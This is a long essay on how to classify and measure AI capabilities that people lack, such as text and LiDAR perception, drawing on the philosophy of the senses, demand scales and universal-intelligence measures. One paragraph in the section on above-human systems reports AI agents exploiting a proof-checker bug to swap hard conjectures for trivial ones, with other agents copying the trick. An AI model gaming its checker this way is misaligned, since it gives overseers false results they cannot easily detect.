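Burnell and colleagues cite the vision scientist David Marr for their rule that a taxonomy should describe what a system accomplishes, not how. In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine or a brain, using a cash register as an example. The top level is what the register does, which is add up prices. Addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that buying nothing should cost nothing and that the order of the items shouldn't change the total. The middle level is how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child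 with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register, while another machine may do the same addition in binary by different steps.

If an AI system differs from people only at the two lower levels, it has an ability that people also have. It still helps to know the mechanism, because different methods fail on different problems. A system that has memorised a table of sums will fail on any sum missing from the table, so a tester who knows about the table can choose one of those.

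Exceeding the human range doesn't create a new ability either, because human limits need not mark natural boundaries. Keeley (2013) notes in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* that infrared and ultraviolet light are named for the limits of human eyes. They differ from red and violet only in wavelength, just as green differs from yellow.

Marr's distinction is harder to apply to inputs. At the top level, Marr describes a process as turning one kind of information into another, so strictly speaking, a system that calculates distances from laser returns does something different from a person who judges them by eye. But putting the same information in a different code, such as writing a price in Roman numerals, is a middle-level difference. So it matters whether a new input carries information that people don't otherwise receive, as laser returns do, or familiar information in another form, as typed text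 does.

### When an input counts as a new sense

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with animals. In a 1962 essay (reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002), Paul Grice described two ways to reject a claimed new sense without disputing the facts. One is to deny that the creature is perceiving at all, since the word "sense" also covers things like a moral sense or a sense of humour. The other is to accept that it is perceiving but argue that it is using a familiar sense through an unfamiliar organ.

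Assessing the second reply requires knowing what makes two senses different. Grice suggested four possible criteria: the features a creature perceives, such as colour or pitch; what the experience is like; the physical stimulus, such as light or sound waves; and the organ, with its connections to the brain. He thought that probably no single criterion was essential.

In 2002 Brian Keeley, a philosopher who draws on the biology of animal behaviour, proposed a stricter account of what counts as a separate sense. *On the Nature of the Senses* (Gray, 2012) lists his four conditions. There must be a distinct class of physical energy to sense, and the creature must have an organ that responds to it and connects properly to the nervous system. The creature must use the organ to guide its behaviour, which excludes organs that no longer do anything. The organ must also have evolved to respond to that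 kind of energy. Keeley considered each condition necessary and the four together sufficient. His account leaves out the features perceived and the character of the experience.

Gray objects that biologists don't count senses this way. A pit viper has eyes and, below them, two small pits that respond to infrared radiation from warm prey. Light and infrared are both electromagnetic radiation, so they count as one sense under the physics condition, but biologists count two. Biologists count the vampire bat's heat-sensing organ as one sense, although it may respond to two classes of energy, radiant heat and the kinetic energy of moving molecules. The bat is a weaker example, because Gray concedes that researchers had not established what its organ responds to.

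*Taxonomising the Senses* (Macpherson, 2011) treats Grice's four criteria as dimensions instead of choosing between them, and locates each sense by how it compares with others on all four. Bat echolocation resembles hearing in its stimulus and organ, but resembles sight in revealing the size, shape and position of distant objects. Bees, like people, have three kinds of colour receptor, but theirs cover a different range of wavelengths, extending into the ultraviolet, so bees don't simply see human colours plus a few more. Macpherson argues that once we have described such similarities and differences, there is no further question about whether two senses are really the same.

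This is good advice for describing a capability, but someone compiling a taxonomy still has to decide whether to add a heading for it. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for deciding this. A decade after Macpherson's paper, O'Callaghan (2021) wrote that "we lack a satisfactory account of what individuates senses".

A taxonomy of faculties doesn't need a rule for counting senses, because however many senses biologists attribute to the viper, all of them belong under perception. DeepMind's perception faculty is already divided by modality, so a new input can be added there. It deserves its own entry if it provides information that the existing inputs don't, or if a system can handle it well while handling the others badly. The same reasoning applies to outputs. Burnell and colleagues list text generation under the generation faculty, although people have to write or type and a language model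 produces text directly.

Keeley's later chapter also distinguishes sensing something through a dedicated organ from using a device that converts it into something one can already sense. A viper has an organ dedicated to infrared, while a soldier wearing night-vision goggles detects infrared only because the goggles convert it into visible light. This distinction is useful for AI systems with tools. For example, a language model might call a separate program that uses a laser scanner to compile a written list of nearby obstacles. The whole system would then have laser perception, but the language model would only be reading the list.

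### Admitting a new faculty

A new heading at the top of a taxonomy needs stronger grounds than a new modality. In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner published a set of criteria for recognising a separate intelligence, as part of the theory of multiple intelligences. As White (2008), in *Illusory Intelligences?*, explains, a candidate first has to involve solving and finding problems in ways that matter within a culture. Gardner then looks for eight signs:

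- brain damage can isolate the ability
- some prodigies or savants have it to an exceptional degree
- it has an identifiable core operation
- it develops along a distinctive path toward expert performance
- it has a plausible evolutionary history
- psychological experiments support it
- test scores support it
- people can encode it in a system of symbols

A candidate intelligence needs to satisfy only a majority of Gardner's criteria, so they are less demanding than they look. Willingham shows in *Reframing the Mind* that humour and memory would both qualify, and he is prepared to defend smell and spelling too. Adding these four and splitting spatial intelligence into near and far space would raise the total from eight to 13.

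Willingham also explains why evidence that two abilities are separate can mislead. Suppose mathematical reasoning uses five mental processes, A to E, and spatial reasoning uses B to F. Damage to A would impair mathematical reasoning and leave spatial reasoning intact, so the two would seem separate even though they share four of their five processes. Willingham thinks test scores are the best evidence of independence, and criticizes Gardner for largely ignoring them.

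White objects that the criteria depend on value judgements. Gardner rejected the ability to recognise faces because cultures did not seem to value it highly, but social life would hardly be possible if most people couldn't recognise their friends and relatives.

Gardner's criteria would be even more permissive for machines. Chess fits easily under problem solving, yet it could qualify as a separate faculty because it shows five of the eight signs. An engineer can remove a chess program from a larger system without harming the rest, and many programs play only chess. Chess has a core operation, evaluating positions and moves. AlphaZero progressed from random moves to expert play, and players record their games in a standard notation.

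Test scores alone can't show whether a capability is new either, because an ability that only one model has will produce no correlations across models. It is more practical to try to rule out other explanations by converting the input into a form people can use, giving them tools to produce the output, and allowing them plenty of time. If people can then do at least easy versions of the task, the system probably doesn't have a new function.

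Engineers already make conversions of this kind for blind people. Macpherson describes devices in which a camera controls a grid of vibrating pins pressed against the user's back. With practice, users can find their way around and identify objects at a distance, although the information reaches them through the skin. But the test is fair only if the conversion doesn't do the task itself. If a program marked every pedestrian in a laser scan, people could point to the marks without interpreting the scan.

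If people still fail at the easiest versions, a new function is a serious possibility, but the conversion may have lost something important, or the task may be far beyond the human range. For example, AI models can recognise a patient's race from X-rays and radiologists looking at the same images can't, but sorting images into categories is still visual perception.

The result also depends on how broadly one describes the function. If a thousand copies of a model each learned something different and then merged what they had learned into one model, that would sound like a new function, because people can't merge memories. But it could also be described as "learning from others", which children do in any classroom. Broadening or narrowing the description can make almost any capability seem familiar or new. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the existing entries would help predict how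 well a system does the task. If tests of learning and memory predicted how well models merged knowledge, a separate faculty would add little.

### Misjudging machines in both directions

Before classifying a capability, testers need to know whether a system has it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of underestimating AI systems by holding them to human standards without justification.

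They call one of these errors auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure. In one experiment they discuss, researchers tested whether language models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Asking the models which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. The question required the models to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from following its rules.

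Unequal conditions can have the same effect. In one study, people received instructions, training and feedback for a test on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, while language models got no preparation. The people did better. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also identify two causes inside the model. One is too little computation. An experimental model filled in the blank in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". Its top answer was "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The other cause is interference, as when a model has learned a general method for a type of addition but memorised answers still disrupt it.

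Auxiliary oversight means overlooking unrelated factors that cause a model to fail a test of an ability it has. This mistake can make a familiar ability look like a new one. A tester who wrongly concluded that a model had no grasp of grammar would need another explanation for its fluent prose, and might attribute it to some unfamiliar ability.

The other error is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a successful model because it doesn't work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf say a model can add if it has learned a general procedure for addition, even if no person uses that procedure. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't add, because it has no procedure to apply to new cases. Their test is whether the method is general and flexible.

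Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and read human faculties into machines. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They identify five underlying assumptions, including that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on benchmarks meant for people. In their view, these assumptions are often useful but may keep researchers from exploring alternatives. A tester using a human taxonomy might classify an unfamiliar capability under the nearest human term and stop investigating it.

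Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting from human abilities, but using them as a guide for the search, not as requirements. Researchers would then revise their categories as they learned more about the mechanisms inside models, and could eventually end up with quite a different list. This approach is compatible with DeepMind's decision to disregard mechanisms if mechanisms serve only as evidence of abilities. Looking inside a model can help establish whether it has a general ability or a memorised table, even if the taxonomy lists only the ability.

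### Text perception

DeepMind's taxonomy already includes one capability that people lack, the direct perception of text. A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives the language model a numerical code for each. It might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness". The model then turns each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learned in training. The code for "happiness" doesn't show that the word contains two *p*'s, so the model has to learn that separately. Burnell and colleagues call this process flawed and lossy, like other forms of perception, and connect it with models' difficulty with spelling and sensitivity to small changes in a text.

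The criteria give different answers about whether this is a new sense:

| Criterion | Is text perception new? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function (Marr) | No | People also understand written language |
| Features perceived (Grice) | Mostly no | The model gets the words, usually without the typeface or layout |
| Character of experience (Grice) | Unknown | Nobody can compare a model's experience, if it has any, with a reader's |
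| Physical stimulus (Grice, Keeley) | Unclear | The model needs no light or touch, but text is not a class of physical energy |
| Organ and connections (Grice, Keeley) | Yes | The tokenizer and embeddings are a separate route into the model |
| Use in behaviour (Keeley) | Meets the condition | The model's answers depend on the text |
| Dedication (Keeley) | Meets it loosely | Engineers and training shaped the route, not evolution |

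On a strict reading of Keeley, a sense must meet all four conditions, so text perception, which fails the physics condition, does not count as one. That seems a poor reason to leave text perception out of a taxonomy for machines, which can receive the same text from a disk, a keyboard or a network.

Text perception is easier to classify once the input is converted, because people can read the same words on paper. It is a new input that serves an old function, so it makes sense to place it under perception. It also deserves its own entry there, because a system can have it without being able to see. GPT-4, for example, could read but scored zero for visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment.

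For text perception, Burnell and colleagues use a person reading by eye as the minimum standard, because they see it as in one sense an "easier" version of reading, in which the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. That standard covers comprehension, but their entry for text perception also includes telling symbols apart, where the comparison with readers is less useful. For example, a model may be able to distinguish the Latin letter "a" from its Cyrillic counterpart because the two have different computer codes, although they look identical in most typefaces. The same model may fail to count the letters in a word that any reader could spell. Requiring a model to understand text as well as a person does is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't reveal either difference.

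Burnell and colleagues concede that text perception is "not strictly a fundamental capability that humans have". They include it because text is central to society and to how AI systems learn, and because language models do so much with it. These reasons are about usefulness, and they could also apply to other non-human inputs and outputs. The taxonomy was thus never purely human. It is also not quite consistent about outputs, since it has an entry for text that a model produces without a hand but none for images produced the same way.

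## Measuring an ability that no human has

Burnell and colleagues compare a system with people by percentile, which is undefined for a task like interpreting raw laser data because people can't do it. Testers could instead rate the difficulty of the task itself, average the system's performance over every possible task, or calculate the best possible result. They could also compare the system with people who have better equipment, or with the results that people get by other means.

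### Rating the task

A demand scale rates how much of an ability a task requires, whoever or whatever attempts it. The most developed set is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. It has 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person needs to complete it, both of which make it harder without requiring more skill. The researchers adapted the capabilities from the fourteen used by Tolan and colleagues, dropping those that a text-only model can't show, such as hearing.

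Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and has a rubric with three sample tasks per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, three people per question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

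To find a model's level in logical reasoning, testers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than logical reasoning. They then calculate how often the model succeeds at each level. Suppose the results are:

| Demand level | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 32% |

These results fit the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(1.23(*l* − 3.4))), where *l* is the demand level. The model's ability is 3.4, the level at which the curve passes 50 percent. At level 5, the curve predicts a success rate of about 12 percent.

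An ability measured this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62 percent of the relevant natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would push its average score below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas adding models can change the results of a factor analysis.

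Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K but 13.3 percent on a set of olympiad problems, though both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The typical GSM8K question has reasoning demands of 2 or less, while the olympiad problems have demands of around 4 or 5.

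The researchers also trained a small program for each of 15 models to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. The programs' ranking scores, calculated as in the study of race in X-rays (0.5 is guessing), averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. Its score on new tasks was slightly lower, at 0.79, but it needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the small programs needed four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

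Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a more impressive figure of about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems to be the paper's best ranking score, 0.882 for GPT-4o, which came from familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

### Demand levels when nobody can do the task

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a 2026 paper that reuses the ADeLe ratings, describes a question's demands as what a fully competent solver must have to answer it correctly. That solver need not be human, but the levels still depend on people. For the knowledge levels, Zhou and colleagues had in mind elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They noticed that roughly one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer a question at level *l*, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. By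 this rule, almost everyone can do a level-1 task, one person in ten a level-2 task, and one in a thousand a level-4 task.

The researchers leave proper calibration to future work, and one of their examples doesn't fit the rule. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. They suggest this may be level 4 for modelling other minds, which would mean only one person in a thousand gets it right. Yet in CogBattery's human data, people got almost all such false-belief questions right. The scale may still order social tasks sensibly, but level 4 for modelling other minds can't mean the same as level 4 in chemistry.

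The rule gives no level for an ability that people lack, because no one would succeed even in an enormous sample. It also fails at high levels of abilities that people have, because level 11 would mean that one person in ten billion succeeds, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

Testers could instead base the levels on features of the task. For recognising objects in laser scans, level 1 might be an isolated car made up of 1,000 points, and level 5 a half-hidden bicycle made up of 20. Testers could then plot success against level and read off an ability as before. This would show which of two systems is better and which scans each is likely to get wrong. But the levels would not be comparable with those on other scales, so a system at level 3 for laser scans and level 4 for logic would not necessarily be better at logic. Zhou and colleagues considered generating reasoning problems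 of increasing complexity in a similar way and decided against it, partly for this reason.

The existing scales could still help when an unfamiliar task also requires abilities that humans have. Interpreting a laser scan, for example, requires some spatial reasoning. ADeLe already has a scale for that, so testers could check whether weak spatial reasoning explains a system's failures.

ADeLe's designers expect to add scales, but each new scale must describe something people can understand. The *ADELE technical blog* also explains that the approach assumes all cognitive tasks share a moderate number of basic capabilities, which vary in degree among people, animals and machines. That assumption is least secure for capabilities that humans lack. The first version of ADeLe covers only text and has very few good questions at level 5 or above.

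### Averaging over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. At each step, the environment provides an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

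In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, and the coins are the observation. An agent that notices the coins are biased can change its guesses and earn more.

Their measure adds up an agent's success in every environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent.
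- *μ* is an environment, including its rules for giving rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

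Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only three environments, and two agents earned these rewards in them:

| Shortest program | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total score** | | **0.128** | **0.092** |

Agent A wins, although B does better in two of the three environments and is perfect in the most complex one. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

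The formula can account for non-human capabilities because it treats laser returns as another kind of observation. An agent that can use them gets credit wherever they help it earn rewards, but in practice the credit would be negligible. If the shortest program that simulates a street and its laser returns is a million bits long, that environment's weight is 2^−1,000,000. The formula also produces a single total, which doesn't show which abilities contributed to it.

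Nobody can calculate the score exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can find the complexity of every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that works requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, concedes that the choice of language may matter in practice.

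A practical test has to use a sample of environments. The AGI Society's list of proposed AGI tests includes one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and is meant to suit agents of very different levels and speeds. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype from this family of tests to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. One aim was to check whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence.

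Q-learning scored about as well as the people. Hardly anyone would conclude that the program was as intelligent as a person, so the result counts against the test. The sampled environments were probably too simple to require most of what people are good at. Insa Cabrera's proposed next steps for the project included adapting the complexity better and adding social behaviour. The experiment also shows why a human comparison remains useful even for a measure that doesn't need one, since without the human scores there would have been little reason to doubt the program's result.

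*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes the more practical approach of measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills, including skills outside the human domain. For laser scans, testers could count how many labelled examples a system needs before it recognises 90 percent of objects. This requires no human scores, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the 90 percent threshold.

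### The best possible result

For some tasks, testers can calculate the best possible score. If the two coins in Legg and Hutter's game are fair, one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one head is right 50 percent of the time, and no strategy does better. A player who guesses at random is right a third of the time. A system that scores 48 percent therefore covers 88 percent of the distance from chance to the best possible score, although 48 percent would look poor on its own.

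An ideal observer is a hypothetical test-taker that makes the best possible use of the available information. Vision scientists use it to study people, but the same calculation works for any sensor whose errors they understand. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a laser pulse travels out and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond produces a distance error of about 15 centimetres. If a system's distance estimates from single pulses are already about that accurate, better software won't help much, though averaging several pulses might.

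Testers can also use an ideal observer to compare a person and a machine that receive different information, by scoring each against the best possible use of its own input. A high score doesn't guarantee that a system is useful, because its sensor may be poor even if the system uses the input perfectly.

The main difficulty is calculating the ideal. All the probabilities are known for coins, but nobody can write down the probability of every arrangement of cars, people and reflections that could have produced a given scan of a busy street. Testers could build a simulated street where they know the probabilities, but a system might do well there and badly on a real one.

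Genewein and colleagues list more general limits from physics and mathematics: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the finite precision of measurements and the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve. They warn that these limits rarely settle whether a particular capability is possible. For example, no realistic computer could search enough positions to play chess perfectly, but programs play extremely well without searching that many. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximate solution can be by finding one and running it.

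### People with instruments

Testers can still use percentiles if they give people a suitable instrument. Most bats call at frequencies too high for people to hear, but a bat detector converts the calls into audible sound, and naturalists learn to recognise species from that sound. Testers could play recordings to 100 naturalists with detectors and give the original ultrasound to an AI system. If the system identified more calls correctly than 80 of them, it would be at the 80th percentile of naturalists with that detector.

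A simple detector discards some of the information in a call, so the system may score higher because it has better data, not because it interprets the data better. An improved detector could also lower the system's percentile without any change to the system.

Genewein and colleagues face the same problem in defining superintelligence relative to people. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore compare superintelligence with people who have only the technology and cultural resources of 2010. Testers could similarly specify the instrument, its software version and how much training people had with it. The comparison would then stay fixed, though it would gradually become less relevant to what people can do.

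### Results in the world

Sometimes people can achieve the same goal without the non-human ability, so testers can compare results. Suppose a robot finds landmines with ground-penetrating radar. People can't sense radar, but human teams also clear mines, and testers can compare how many mines per hectare the robot and the teams leave behind. The AGI Society mentions that the self-driving car company Waymo similarly compares its cars' crash rates with human benchmarks.

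Users and regulators usually care about outcomes, and testers can measure outcomes without deciding which faculty produced them. But serious failures are often rare, so testers need a lot of data. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. To show that the robot misses fewer than one mine in 1,000, testers would have to bury about 3,000 dummy mines and see it find every one, and they would have to bury more if it missed any.

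For the comparison to be fair, both sides must also work under similar conditions. A robot that works only on flat, dry ground should leave fewer mines behind than teams who also clear wet hillsides. Even after testers correct for this, the result measures the performance of the whole system. The robot might win because it never gets tired, even if it is mediocre at interpreting radar.

### Above the human range

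Genewein and colleagues discuss systems that are better than people at nearly everything. They place AGI, superintelligence and a theoretical maximum on a continuum based on Legg and Hutter's score. AGI performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The maximum is AIXI, an agent that has the highest possible score but that no computer can run exactly.

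They do not use the score literally, and they see little need for exact thresholds as long as the levels are clearly far apart. The continuum is therefore a reasonable way to think about progress, but a poor way to measure it. They admit that their definition of superintelligence would lead to completely impractical benchmarks, since a baseline would require hiring a whole research field for ten years, and that nobody yet knows how to design a finite, practical benchmark for *general* superhuman intelligence.

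One method the report suggests is competition between systems, which is how people already evaluate chess programs that no human can beat. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 200-point lead therefore means about 0.76 points per game. Ratings can keep rising long after even the best human is too weak to be a useful opponent. However, the ratings measure only how a program compares with its rivals, and many abilities, including most kinds of perception, have no natural contest. The report's other suggestions include AI systems that write tests for one another, tests of data compression, and indirect measures such as gains in economic productivity.

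Automated tests can also reward the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A mathematician could read the altered problem and see what had happened. With an ability that no person has, a spurious high score may be much harder to notice, which is a good reason to check it against some outcome that people can observe.

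### Choosing a standard

If an ability differs from a human one only in its mechanism, testers can still compare the system with people, because people can take the same test. For other abilities, the choice of standard depends mostly on whether people can attempt the task with help and whether anyone can calculate the best possible result. A universal test is the least useful standard for a single capability because it averages over many others. Where two standards are available, testers should probably report both. For example, comparing a system with an ideal observer can show that it uses its sensor well, but testers have to measure outcomes to find out whether the sensor is good enough for the job.

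| Kind of capability | Suitable standard | What the result tells testers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ability beyond the human range | Demand scale with extra levels, or contests between systems | The difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time, or its rank among rivals | Human difficulty can't define the highest levels, and ratings depend on the rivals |
| New input whose errors are well understood | Ideal observer | How close the system comes to the best possible use of its data | Nobody can calculate the ideal for most real scenes |
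| New input that an instrument can convert for people | People with that instrument | A percentile among equipped people | The instrument may lose information or improve |
| New input or output that serves a familiar goal | Outcomes compared with people's | Whether the system achieves the goal more often or more safely | Slow for rare failures, and describes the whole system |
| New function, or an input that people can't use even with help | Demand scale based on features of the task | Which versions of the task the system can do | Levels are not comparable with those for other abilities |
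| General ability to learn unfamiliar tasks | Sample of environments from a universal test | Average reward across the sample | Depends heavily on which environments the sample includes |

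## Where LiDAR perception fits

A LiDAR sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so it bounced off an object about 30 metres away. The sensor also records the direction of each pulse, and a computer uses the direction and distance to calculate the three coordinates of the spot where the pulse bounced off.

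The cars that collected nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, carried six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam LiDAR that turned 20 times a second, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). *3DPillars* (2025) reports that each turn produces around 30,000 points. If they were spread evenly, each beam would contribute about 940, or one every 20 centimetres around a circle with a 30-metre radius. At that distance, a pedestrian half a metre wide would get two or three points from each beam that reached them, and at 60 metres one or two.

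A neural network has to turn these points into objects. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Waymo built to label recorded scans. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object, giving its position, size, heading and type. A tracker then links the boxes from one scan to the next, so the system treats a van in fifty scans as one van. One scan may show the van's back and another its side, so other networks combine the van's points from all the scans to correct the boxes. They give a parked vehicle a single box for the whole recording.

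LiDAR points carry no colour, and camera images do not give distances directly, so developers often combine the two. *LandV* (2026) presents a model that generates both video and LiDAR scans of a street. A version with video alone rendered a truck's cab red in one camera view and pale yellow in the next, while the combined model kept it red in both. A version with LiDAR alone produced mostly road surface, and adding video recovered a roadside sign. These are two selected examples, but they illustrate how each input can correct errors in the other.

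### What DeepMind's perception faculty already covers

Most of what a self-driving car does with laser points already has a name in the DeepMind taxonomy, usually under vision.

| Entry under perception | What it includes | How it applies to LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | Brightness, contrast, colour, depth, movement and simple shapes | Depth, movement and shape apply, but colour does not |
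| High-level vision | Recognising, locating and counting objects, understanding scenes, reading | Nearly all of it applies, except reading |
| Hearing | Includes judging the direction of a sound and the distance to its source | Similar purpose, different signal |
| Text | Telling symbols apart, understanding language and code | Does not apply |
| Other modalities | Touch, smell and temperature, as examples without details | LiDAR could go here |
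| Combining senses | Using information from several modalities together | Applies to LiDAR with cameras or radar |

Burnell and colleagues define visual perception as taking in visual information "from light". LiDAR uses laser pulses, which are light, usually infrared, so LiDAR perception might already count as vision if the definition is read literally. They presumably didn't intend this, since they name LiDAR perception as a capability that humans lack.

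The taxonomy still doesn't cover two parts of LiDAR perception. The first is active sensing, in which a system sends out a signal and learns from what comes back. The taxonomy describes perception as taking information in, and has no entry for choosing where to aim a pulse or how strong to make it. The second is interpreting the points and the gaps among them. A missing return may mean open sky, or a surface that absorbed the light or reflected it elsewhere. A system could recognise objects in photographs very well and still misinterpret missing returns.

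Adding LiDAR also increases the number of sensory integration tests, because Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure integration for every combination of modalities. Vision, hearing and text can combine in four ways (three pairs and all three together). With LiDAR there are eleven combinations. Testers would need to choose the ones that matter for a given system, and Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently.

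### Equipment, modality or sense

One could leave LiDAR out because a sensor is equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch for this reason, and their argument also applies to LiDAR, though they do not discuss it. Replacing a 32-beam sensor with a finer one could improve a car's detection of pedestrians without making its software more intelligent.

This is a good reason to keep the sensor's quality out of the score, but not to leave out how well a system interprets the sensor's data. A camera is equipment too, and Hendrycks and colleagues still score visual processing. Testers can at least roughly separate interpretation from sensor quality. For example, the official nuScenes scoring leaves out any object that produced no laser or radar return, so a detector is not penalized for objects those sensors missed entirely.

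Echolocation is a useful test of the equipment argument because some people do it without equipment. They click with their tongues and listen to the echoes, from which they can judge the position, distance, size, shape and texture of silent objects, according to *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*.

*Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (Thaler, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) measured how finely eight blind people with years of practice could judge distance this way. An experimenter held a wooden disc 50 or 150 centimetres away, then moved it while the participant blocked their ears and hummed. The participant clicked for about six seconds at each position and said whether the disc was now nearer or farther. On average, participants could detect a change of 3 centimetres at the shorter distance and 7 centimetres at the longer one, or about 5 percent. The disc's size made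 no difference at 150 centimetres. Sighted people do much worse. In *Ranging in Human Sonar*, they could detect changes of around 20 centimetres at a distance of 75 centimetres.

A 3-centimetre change in distance alters the return time of an echo by about 0.17 milliseconds and that of a laser pulse by 0.2 nanoseconds. But people may not be timing echoes the way a LiDAR times pulses. At 50 centimetres, many of the clicks were still sounding when the echo arrived, so there was no silent gap to time.

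Skill matters here, since all these people had ordinary ears. Four of the eight experts had started clicking at 29 or older. Equipment can matter too. *People's Ability to Detect Objects Using Click-Based Echolocation* (Thaler and Castillo-Serrano, 2016) found that 27 sighted beginners generally detected objects better when a loudspeaker on their heads made the clicks than when they clicked with their mouths. Two blind experts did equally well either way. Two people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a better signal helps most when skill is poor. A fair test of LiDAR perception should therefore hold the sensor fixed and vary the software.

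LiDAR perception has a better claim to being a new sense than human echolocation, which uses the ears. A LiDAR has its own detector and its own signal, and these are among the things philosophers use to tell senses apart. Bats complicate the comparison because they also locate objects with their ears, but both they and human echolocators control the signal they send out, as LiDAR does and ordinary vision does not. Bats call more loudly when a reflecting surface is farther away, and the blind experts made more and louder clicks when the echo was weaker.

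Even a new sense would go under perception. It matters more for the taxonomy whether LiDAR perception serves a function that people already have, and the evidence is fairly clear that it does. People routinely label cars and pedestrians in laser scans after a program draws the points on a screen, even though the program doesn't mark the objects. LiDAR perception is best classed as a new modality that serves the existing functions of locating and recognising things.

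LiDAR perception should have its own entry beside vision, and that entry should describe active sensing. This would also help classify human echolocation. The closest existing entry is sound localization, which concerns finding the source of a sound, but a blind person who clicks at a wall is locating a silent object. So LiDAR looks non-human partly because the taxonomy leaves out active sensing in humans too.

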